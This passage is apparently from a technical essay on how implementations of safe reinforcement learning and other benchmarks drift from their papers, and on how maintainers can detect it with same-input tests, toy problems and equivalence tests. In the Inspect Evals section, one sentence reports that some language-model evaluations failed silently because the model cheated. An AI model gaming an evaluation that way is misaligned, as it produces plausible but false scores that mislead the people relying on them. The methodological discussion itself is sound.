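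Tuning is one likely source of such interactions. Suppose method A scores 100 with a learning rate of 0.0003 and 80 with 0.001, while method B does the reverse. With the best learning rate for each, the methods tie at 100. But if a library's developers chose 0.0003 while working on A and the library uses it for both methods, A wins by 20 points. Running both methods in the same code with the same settings therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

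Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to their settings. SafePO uses the same starting multiplier and multiplier learning rate for PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, but the two algorithms change the policy at different speeds, so the same multiplier schedule may suit one better. Update rules can also differ within a single library. For the multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO replaces Adam with plain gradient descent and raises the learning rate from 0.035 to 0.78.

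The amount of tuning also matters. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of each vary across settings with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of 25 random settings will score about 20 points above the mean, while a single random setting will score at the mean. Spoor and colleagues' fixed multiplier was the best match out of 25, while their PID controller had a single configuration, so their results don't compare equally tuned methods.

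A shared codebase can also spread an error, such as the apparent sign error in OmniSafe's CPO, to many studies. If most researchers use that library, their results will agree with one another but may all be wrong about CPO.

### Requiring replication

The strictest position is that comparisons across codebases are unsound until someone repeats them with other implementations. The argument for it is that the algorithm effect and the implementation effect can't be separated in the first equation for the gap. The best evidence is the DDPG replication by Hundal and colleagues, in which two of three conclusions no longer held. They recommend such replications for notable studies that treated implementations as interchangeable.

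As a general rule, this is too lenient in one way and too strict for very large effects. When PPO's cost is 20 or 30 times as high, readers don't need a second implementation to believe that a speed constraint makes robots break the speed limit less often. Replication also takes a lot of compute. Hundal and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of GPU time, mostly to compare implementations of a single algorithm.

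The rule is too lenient because it exempts comparisons within one codebase. Sharing a codebase removes the effect that implementation has on all methods equally, but implementation details can still help one method more than another, and the PPO and TRPO results above show how large that difference can be. A close ranking from a single library needs checking in a second implementation just as much as a ranking from two libraries does.

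Different kinds of replication also test different things. Rerunning the original code with new seeds tests only whether the result was due to chance. A re-implementation that copies the original line by line tests little more, because it inherits the same undocumented choices. A version written from the paper tests whether the published description is sufficient, but if the result changes, nobody can tell at first whether the original had a hidden advantage or the new version has a bug.

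When two algorithms perform similarly, running both in both libraries is the most informative way to compare them. This need not take more computing time, since ten seeds of each algorithm in one library make 20 runs, and so do five seeds of each in two libraries. Seed noise affects the average gap equally in both designs, but the second also shows whether the gap changes with the code. If TRPO-Lagrangian is safer by a similar amount in both libraries, the evidence for the claim is much stronger than ten seeds in one library could provide. If the gap reverses, the researcher learns that the result depends on the implementation before publishing a claim about the algorithm. The extra work is mainly configuring the second library correctly and giving all four programs the same opportunity for tuning.

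## How benchmark maintainers can detect drift

Maintainers can start with checks that take a few hours, such as writing down the differences they already know about, and move on to checks that take months of computing time. The quick checks mostly compare formulas, and the slow ones compare results. The order matters because full training runs can show that two programs differ but give little indication of why. The times in the table are rough estimates.

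| Check | Cost | Drift it can catch | Drift it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written list of departures | Hours | Choices the developers made knowingly | Anything nobody has noticed |
| Audit by a language model | Minutes | Contradictions between paper and code | Many omissions from the paper |
| Same-input test | Seconds | Different formulas, optimizers and averaging rules | Differences in the simulator, errors that both programs share |
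| Problem with a known answer | Minutes | Wrong signs, limits and reward scales | Details that matter only in large problems |
| Full training runs | Days to months | The combined effect of all differences | Small effects |
| Reruns after each release | As above, each time | Changed defaults and dependencies | Drift present since the first release |

### Listing departures from the paper

Maintainers can detect drift most easily by keeping a file that lists each departure from the paper, with the paper's formula, the code's formula and the reason for the change. For SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian, the list would include dividing by $1+\lambda$, using Adam for the multiplier, and using total episode cost instead of discounted cost. Ji and colleagues instead write that they implemented every algorithm "strictly according to the original paper" and compared their code line by line with established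 codebases. A list would be more useful than this general assurance because users could check it and report what is missing.

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems can train AI models, has stricter rules. *Contributing*, a guide from MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs MLPerf, requires each reference implementation to come with a list of the settings that participants may tune and the values they may choose. Any other setting must have the correct value by default. Under a rule like that, TRL's developers would have had to change the specification before setting GRPO's KL penalty to zero by default.

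Language models can suggest unnoticed departures to add to the list. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a single GPT-5.4 agent found 59 percent of the known mismatches, so a report of no mismatches is weak evidence that none exist. If a repository contains six mismatches and the agent has an independent 59 percent chance of finding each, it will find all six only 4 percent of the time.

### Giving two programs the same input

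Maintainers can find many of the remaining differences without training an agent. They record one batch of observations, actions, rewards and costs, copy the same weights into two implementations, and run one update on that batch in each. Then they compare the advantages, loss, gradient, updated weights and updated multiplier, in that order. The first quantity that differs shows roughly where the programs diverge. For example, if an action has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 1, the combined advantage is 0.5 in a program that follows the paper's objective and 0.25 in one that divides by $1+\lambda$.

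Many differences are invisible at the start of training. When $\lambda$ is zero, dividing by $1+\lambda$ changes nothing. PPO's clipping has no effect on the first update on a batch. While a language model is identical to its reference model, the $k_2$ and $k_3$ losses have zero gradient. Answers of equal length can also hide a difference, because GRPO's original average then gives the same result as an average over all tokens. A good test therefore uses a saved state from the middle of a training run and answers of unequal length.

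Two correct programs won't agree to the last digit because computers round numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, a tolerance of 0.001 percent is usually reasonable. MLPerf's guide allows reference implementations to use BF16, a 16-bit format with rounding errors of up to 0.4 percent. Errors that large can hide some real differences. For example, dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ changes the standard deviation of a batch of 512 rewards by only 0.1 percent.

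For CPO, SafePO already logs intermediate quantities, including $g^\top H^{-1} b$ and the multipliers for the KL limit and the cost limit. A maintainer could compare these with another library's values. In the earlier two-parameter example of a CPO update, the multiplier $\nu$ for the cost limit should be 0.62, but OmniSafe's formula sets it to zero. Comparing $\nu$ alone would have revealed the apparent sign error.

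Maintainers can also compare two ways of running the same program that should give matching results. MLCommons requires developers to verify that gradient accumulation closely matches training on the whole batch. Comparing the two on the same input would have exposed the averaging error that affected Hugging Face's Transformers library until October 2024.

Because both programs get recorded data, the test can't detect differences in the simulator, such as the limit on Atari episode length. It also misses any error that one developer copied from the other.

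### Problems with known answers

A problem small enough to solve by hand can expose errors that two programs share. Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode. A risky action earns a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a safe action earns 0 and 0, and the cost limit is 0.3. If $p$ is the probability of the risky action, the Lagrangian objective is

$$p - \lambda\,(p - 0.3) = (1-\lambda)\,p + 0.3\,\lambda$$

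When the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 1, the agent gains by taking the risky action more often, so its probability $p$ rises above 0.3 and the violation pushes $\lambda$ up. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent gains by taking it less often, so $p$ falls below 0.3 and $\lambda$ comes down. The two balance only at $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 0.3$, which are the values a correct program should produce.

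Training may not settle at this point. With small gradient steps, $p$ and $\lambda$ can keep circling it, so the test should use averages over many updates instead of the final policy. Under the textbook rule for the multiplier, and provided that $\lambda$ never reaches zero after the start, the average of $p$ over $N$ updates satisfies

$$\bar p - 0.3 = \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta N}$$

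If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and ends at 1 after 10,000 updates with a learning rate of 0.035, the average should be 0.303.

Small changes to the problem expose different faults. In the last row of the table, the agent makes ten choices per episode without knowing which step it is on, and the limit is 3.

| Problem | Fault in the program | Correct result | Result with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | Cost penalty has the wrong sign | 30% risky | 100% risky |
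| One choice | Rewards divided by 10, costs unchanged | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
| One choice | Evaluation always picks the more probable action | 30% risky | 0% risky |
| One choice, risky reward of 2 | Reward and cost advantages standardized separately | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
| Ten choices | Limit applied to discounted cost, with $\gamma = 0.9$ | 30% risky | 46% risky |

The only error in the second row is the reward multiplier. A test of the agent's behaviour alone would miss it, because the agent still takes the risky action 30 percent of the time.

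Preference training has similar problems. Maintainers could use the earlier example of a faulty reward model to check whether a program uses the intended KL penalty or the $k_3$ loss, because the two produce very different shares of strange answers.

A linear model works well for testing attacks on classifiers. If the classifier's score is $3x_1 - 4x_2$ and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the largest possible drop in the score is $0.1 \times (3 + 4) = 0.7$. An attack program that lowers the score by only 0.5 may be limiting the Euclidean length of the change to 0.1 instead of limiting each input separately. RobustBench's automatic warning about failed gradient attacks works on a similar principle.

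These problems can't show that two programs run the same algorithm. SafePO's Adam update and the textbook multiplier update should both eventually average close to 30 percent, though they behave very differently before then. Observation normalization and careful network initialization make little difference in a problem with two actions, but they can determine the result on a simulated humanoid.

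### Why similar scores don't show agreement

To measure the combined effect of the differences, maintainers have to train agents with both programs and compare the results. With only a few runs, a standard significance test that finds no difference doesn't show that the programs agree, though many would conclude that it does. Suppose the number of unsafe steps per episode has a standard deviation of 7.76 between runs, and two implementations truly differ by 5 steps. With five runs of each, a test at the 5 percent level would detect the difference only about 17 percent of the time.

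Hundal and colleagues warn that a non-significant result does not mean there is no effect. For example, after they matched the frame limits for Atlantis, the p-value rose to 0.09, just above the usual threshold, but the highest average score was still about 12 percent above the lowest.

Ji and colleagues' standard for SafePO, that it "outperforms or achieves comparable performance", is even looser because it rules out only worse results. A new version that averaged 20 unsafe steps where the original averaged 40 would pass. Code-level optimizations usually raise scores, so this standard would not detect the kind of drift that made PPO look better than TRPO.

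The standard can also bias a library over time, because developers who debug until their program reaches the published score will find faults that lower their score but may never look for faults that raise it.

### An equivalence test for cost

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on agreement. Maintainers choose a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference they consider unimportant, before they run the experiment. They conclude that two implementations are equivalent only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction:

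$$\left|\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_2\right| + 1.645\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} < \Delta$$

Here $\bar Y_1$ and $\bar Y_2$ are the average costs, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $n$ is the number of runs per implementation. The factor 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5 percent, using the normal approximation. If the implementations truly have the same average cost, a 90 percent chance of passing requires

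$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.645 + 1.645)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

OmniSafe's CPO has a reported cost of 28.84 ± 7.76 on PointGoal1. With $\sigma = 7.76$ and a margin of 5, the formula gives 53 runs per implementation, or 106 in total. With five runs, the second term in the test is 8.1, so no result could establish equivalence within 5. The smallest margin that five runs can support with 90 percent power is about 16, or about 18 using the t-distribution, which is more accurate for so few runs. Even a margin of 16 is too wide to be useful when the cost limit is 25, since a program averaging 25 unsafe steps could count as equivalent to one averaging 40.

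SafePO's CPO has a normalized cost of 1.10 on the same task, or 27.5 unsafe steps, which is 1.3 below OmniSafe's figure. The figures are close, but if each average came from five runs with a standard deviation of 7.76, SafePO's true average could plausibly be anywhere from 9.4 steps below OmniSafe's to 6.7 above it.

These numbers depend on what the 7.76 measures, which OmniSafe's documentation doesn't make clear. It defines the spread in another table as the standard deviation over 10 evaluations "encompassing multiple random seeds", but gives no definition for the table with the costs. The test needs the standard deviation between separately trained agents. If half of the published variance comes from differences between episodes of the same agent, averaging ten episodes per agent would remove most of that half, and 29 runs would be enough. If each of the 10 evaluations was an average over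 five independent agents, single agents would vary more and the test would need 261 runs. Maintainers should therefore measure the spread themselves before choosing the number of runs.

The choice of algorithm and task matters even more. The next table uses OmniSafe's spreads as published and keeps the margin at 5.

| Algorithm and task | Standard deviation of cost | Runs per implementation |
|---|---|---|
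| CPO, Ant velocity | 3.41 | 11 |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 7.76 | 53 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 8.45 | 62 |
| CPO, CarGoal1 | 14.35 | 179 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 34.99 | 1,060 |

Nobody is likely to train more than 2,000 agents to compare two versions of PPO-Lagrangian on one task. A maintainer could instead use a less noisy task, evaluate each agent for longer, or accept a wider margin and state it.

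These calculations assume that the two programs have the same true average. If their averages differ by 2 unsafe steps, which is well within the margin, each program needs 115 runs for a 90 percent chance of passing with CPO on PointGoal1. Equal averages also don't guarantee equal safety. On this task, OmniSafe's CPO and PPO-Lagrangian differ by only 3 unsafe steps on average, but PPO-Lagrangian's spread is more than four times as large. A test of equivalence should therefore cover the spread and the reward as well as the average number of unsafe steps.

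### Reruns after every release

Passing these checks once is little evidence that later versions will pass. The difference in Atari frame limits came from the game interface, so a maintainer who tested only changes to the algorithm's own code would have missed it.

Same-input tests and small problems need so little compute that maintainers can run them after every change. Full training runs make more sense before a release or after an update to the simulator or the deep learning framework. But frequent testing causes false alarms. OmniSafe's benchmark covers 14 tasks, so testing every task at the 5 percent significance level in each of ten releases would produce about seven false alarms even if nothing had changed.

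Maintainers should compare each new release with a fixed original, because comparing it only with the previous release can miss gradual drift. If the average number of unsafe steps rises by 4 in each of five releases, each increase is within a margin of 5, but the last release averages 20 more than the original.

This works only if the original program can still be run. MLCommons requires the developers of an MLPerf reference to package it in a container, fix the version of every dependency, and keep the data and checkpoints available until a year after the benchmark is last used. Many older reinforcement learning programs lack this protection. According to Hundal and colleagues' survey of libraries, OpenAI's Baselines was last changed in 2020. Hardware can also affect results. OmniSafe's developers ran their tests on CPUs, so they recommend CPUs to anyone who wants results as close as possible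 to the published ones.

### MLPerf's reference convergence points

MLPerf has the most systematic check of this kind. Companies rewrite a reference implementation for their own hardware and compete to train the model to a target quality fastest. The rules restrict what they can change. Mattson (2020) shows that participants in one translation benchmark could choose between two versions of Adam and tune only the learning rate and the number of warm-up steps. Later, Kanter, the head of MLPerf, listed standard optimizer definitions among the improvements to MLPerf's method. Such definitions can prevent mismatches like the one between PyTorch's and TensorFlow's formulas for Adam.

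A reference convergence point records how much training the reference implementation needs to reach the target at a particular batch size. If a benchmark requires $N$ runs from each participant, the developers of the reference must run at least $2N$ seeds at each of three or more batch sizes. A program then compares each submission with these runs. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf Training introduction* explains that this comparison is meant to catch submissions that converge faster than the reference. Faster convergence could mean that a company has changed the training method instead of building a faster system.

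*Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, by the participant psyhtest, describes one such failure. The 20 reference runs needed an average of 215,040 training samples, and the checker required a submission to use at least 206,333. The submission averaged 180,576, fewer than the fastest reference run's 196,608. psyhtest proposed either slowing the submission down with a longer warm-up and a different learning rate, or collecting new reference points. The first remedy suggests that the submission may have been better tuned, within the rules. The check detected that the programs behaved differently but couldn't identify which one needed to change.

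MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* explains that MLPerf's organizers adjust a submission's time if the system took fewer passes through the data than the reference with the same settings. For example, if a system finishes nine passes in 90 minutes and the reference needs ten, it would get a time of 100 minutes.

This check is also one-sided, but in the opposite direction to SafePO's. It passes submissions that converge too slowly, which is reasonable in a competition because the company only hurts its own result. It would be a poor rule for safety baselines, because researchers who propose a new algorithm benefit when the baseline does badly. A check on their baseline has to catch weak results as well as strong ones.

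MLPerf can use so few runs partly because its measurements are stable. In MLCommons' figures for current benchmarks, the standard deviation of training length is between 0 and 10 percent of the average, and most benchmarks require ten runs. By comparison, the standard deviation of cost on PointGoal1 is 27 percent of the average for OmniSafe's CPO and 136 percent for its PPO-Lagrangian. MLPerf's developers also choose the target quality to reduce variation in training length. They avoid the steep early part of the learning curve and the flat part at the end, where small differences in quality lead to large differences in training time.

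The checker has itself drifted from its specification, which requires it to discard any reference point that lies above the line between its neighbours, then recheck the point before it. Suppose batch sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 need 10, 12, 17 and 13 passes through the data. The checker should first discard the 17. The 12 then lies above the line from 10 to 13, which gives 11 at a batch size of 200, so it should be discarded too. Because of a programming error, the checker moved on without rechecking and kept the 12. It could then unfairly reject or adjust submissions with a batch size near 200.

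### CleanRL, the Open RL Benchmark and Inspect Evals

CleanRL keeps each algorithm in a single file, which makes drift easier to spot because a reader can compare the whole program with the paper. SafePO's developers adopted a similar style. The drawback is that developers have to copy a correction into every file that contains the same mistake.

The Open RL Benchmark is a public archive of training runs from CleanRL and other libraries, stored with their settings and dependency versions. With an archive like this, maintainers running an equivalence test need new runs only for the new program. If the archive held a very large number of reference runs, the CPO example would require 27 new runs instead of 106. But the stored results also reflect any errors in the code that produced them, and the comparison is valid only if the new runs use the same simulator and evaluation.

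Inspect Evals provides shared reference code for testing language models. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire introduced it as a collection of community-contributed evaluations for safety research from the UK government's AI Security Institute and two partner organizations. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, who maintain the collection, reported in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) that it contained more than 70 evaluations by July 2025. They describe statistical methods for comparing models and quality control for reproducibility as central to their work.

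Users still need to check shared code. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, a project page on a funding site, describes interviews with more than a dozen researchers and engineers, and detailed feedback from eight staff at the British and American government AI institutes. Users said they didn't trust some implementations and repeated the quality checks themselves. Some evaluations crashed, while others failed silently, for example because the tools were badly configured or the model cheated. The sample is small, and a team seeking money has a reason to stress the problems it wants to solve. Even so, the silent failures are worrying because they produce a plausible score.

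The nonprofit Generality Labs now maintains the collection. According to the page for its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released in November, users who find a problem should submit logs that demonstrate it. These logs should help the maintainers separate real faults from misunderstandings. Only approved contributors can change the code. Unlike an MLPerf reference, the package sets only minimum versions for most of its dependencies. Two people who install the same release on different dates can therefore get different versions of them, which might explain a difference in their scores.

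### Who pays, and what to do about frozen errors

Thorough checks take a lot of compute. MLCommons expects a typical reference run to take about seven days on one GPU. At that rate, running 20 seeds at each of three batch sizes for a benchmark with $N = 10$ would take 420 GPU-days, or about 10,000 GPU-hours, roughly what Hundal and colleagues used for their whole study. If all 16 algorithms in SafePO were as noisy as CPO on PointGoal1, testing each against a second implementation on that task would take almost 1,700 training runs.

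MLPerf can afford this because companies gain commercially from its results. MLCommons lists 24 organizations that submitted results to version 6.0 of the training benchmark, including NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Dell. Safe reinforcement learning has no comparable group of sponsors. The university researchers who maintain SafePO and OmniSafe would be paying for checks that mostly benefit other people. It would probably be fairer for those who publish comparisons to share the cost. For example, each team that uses a library's baseline could add its runs to a public archive, and funders could pay for full equivalence tests of the few baselines that appear in most papers. Same-input tests and small problems run on an ordinary computer, so their cost doesn't need to be shared.

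A more basic objection is that freezing a reference implementation also freezes its errors. If OmniSafe's CPO became the official standard, every copy would have to reproduce its apparent sign error, and a program with the correct sign would fail the equivalence test. If OpenAI's PPO became the standard, copies would have to keep its clipped value loss, which lowered performance in Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments.

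The objection is a good reason not to treat agreement with a reference as proof of correctness, but it isn't a reason to change references without notice. *Every Benchmark is Broken* recommends treating benchmarks like open-source software, where anyone can report an error and the maintainers publish a corrected version under a new version number. For CPO, maintainers would keep the old program available so that people can still interpret its results, publish the corrected program as a new version, and report scores for both.

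Updating results for a new benchmark version takes less work for language-model tests than for reinforcement learning. Existing models only have to answer the corrected questions again, whereas researchers have to retrain every algorithm after a correction to a simulator. OmniSafe's main results cover 20 algorithms on 14 tasks, so repeating them with five seeds each would take 1,400 runs. Maintainers will be tempted to leave a known error in place to avoid that work. If they do, they should at least add the error to the list of departures and rerun the most widely used baselines with the correction, so that readers can see how much the error affects the results.
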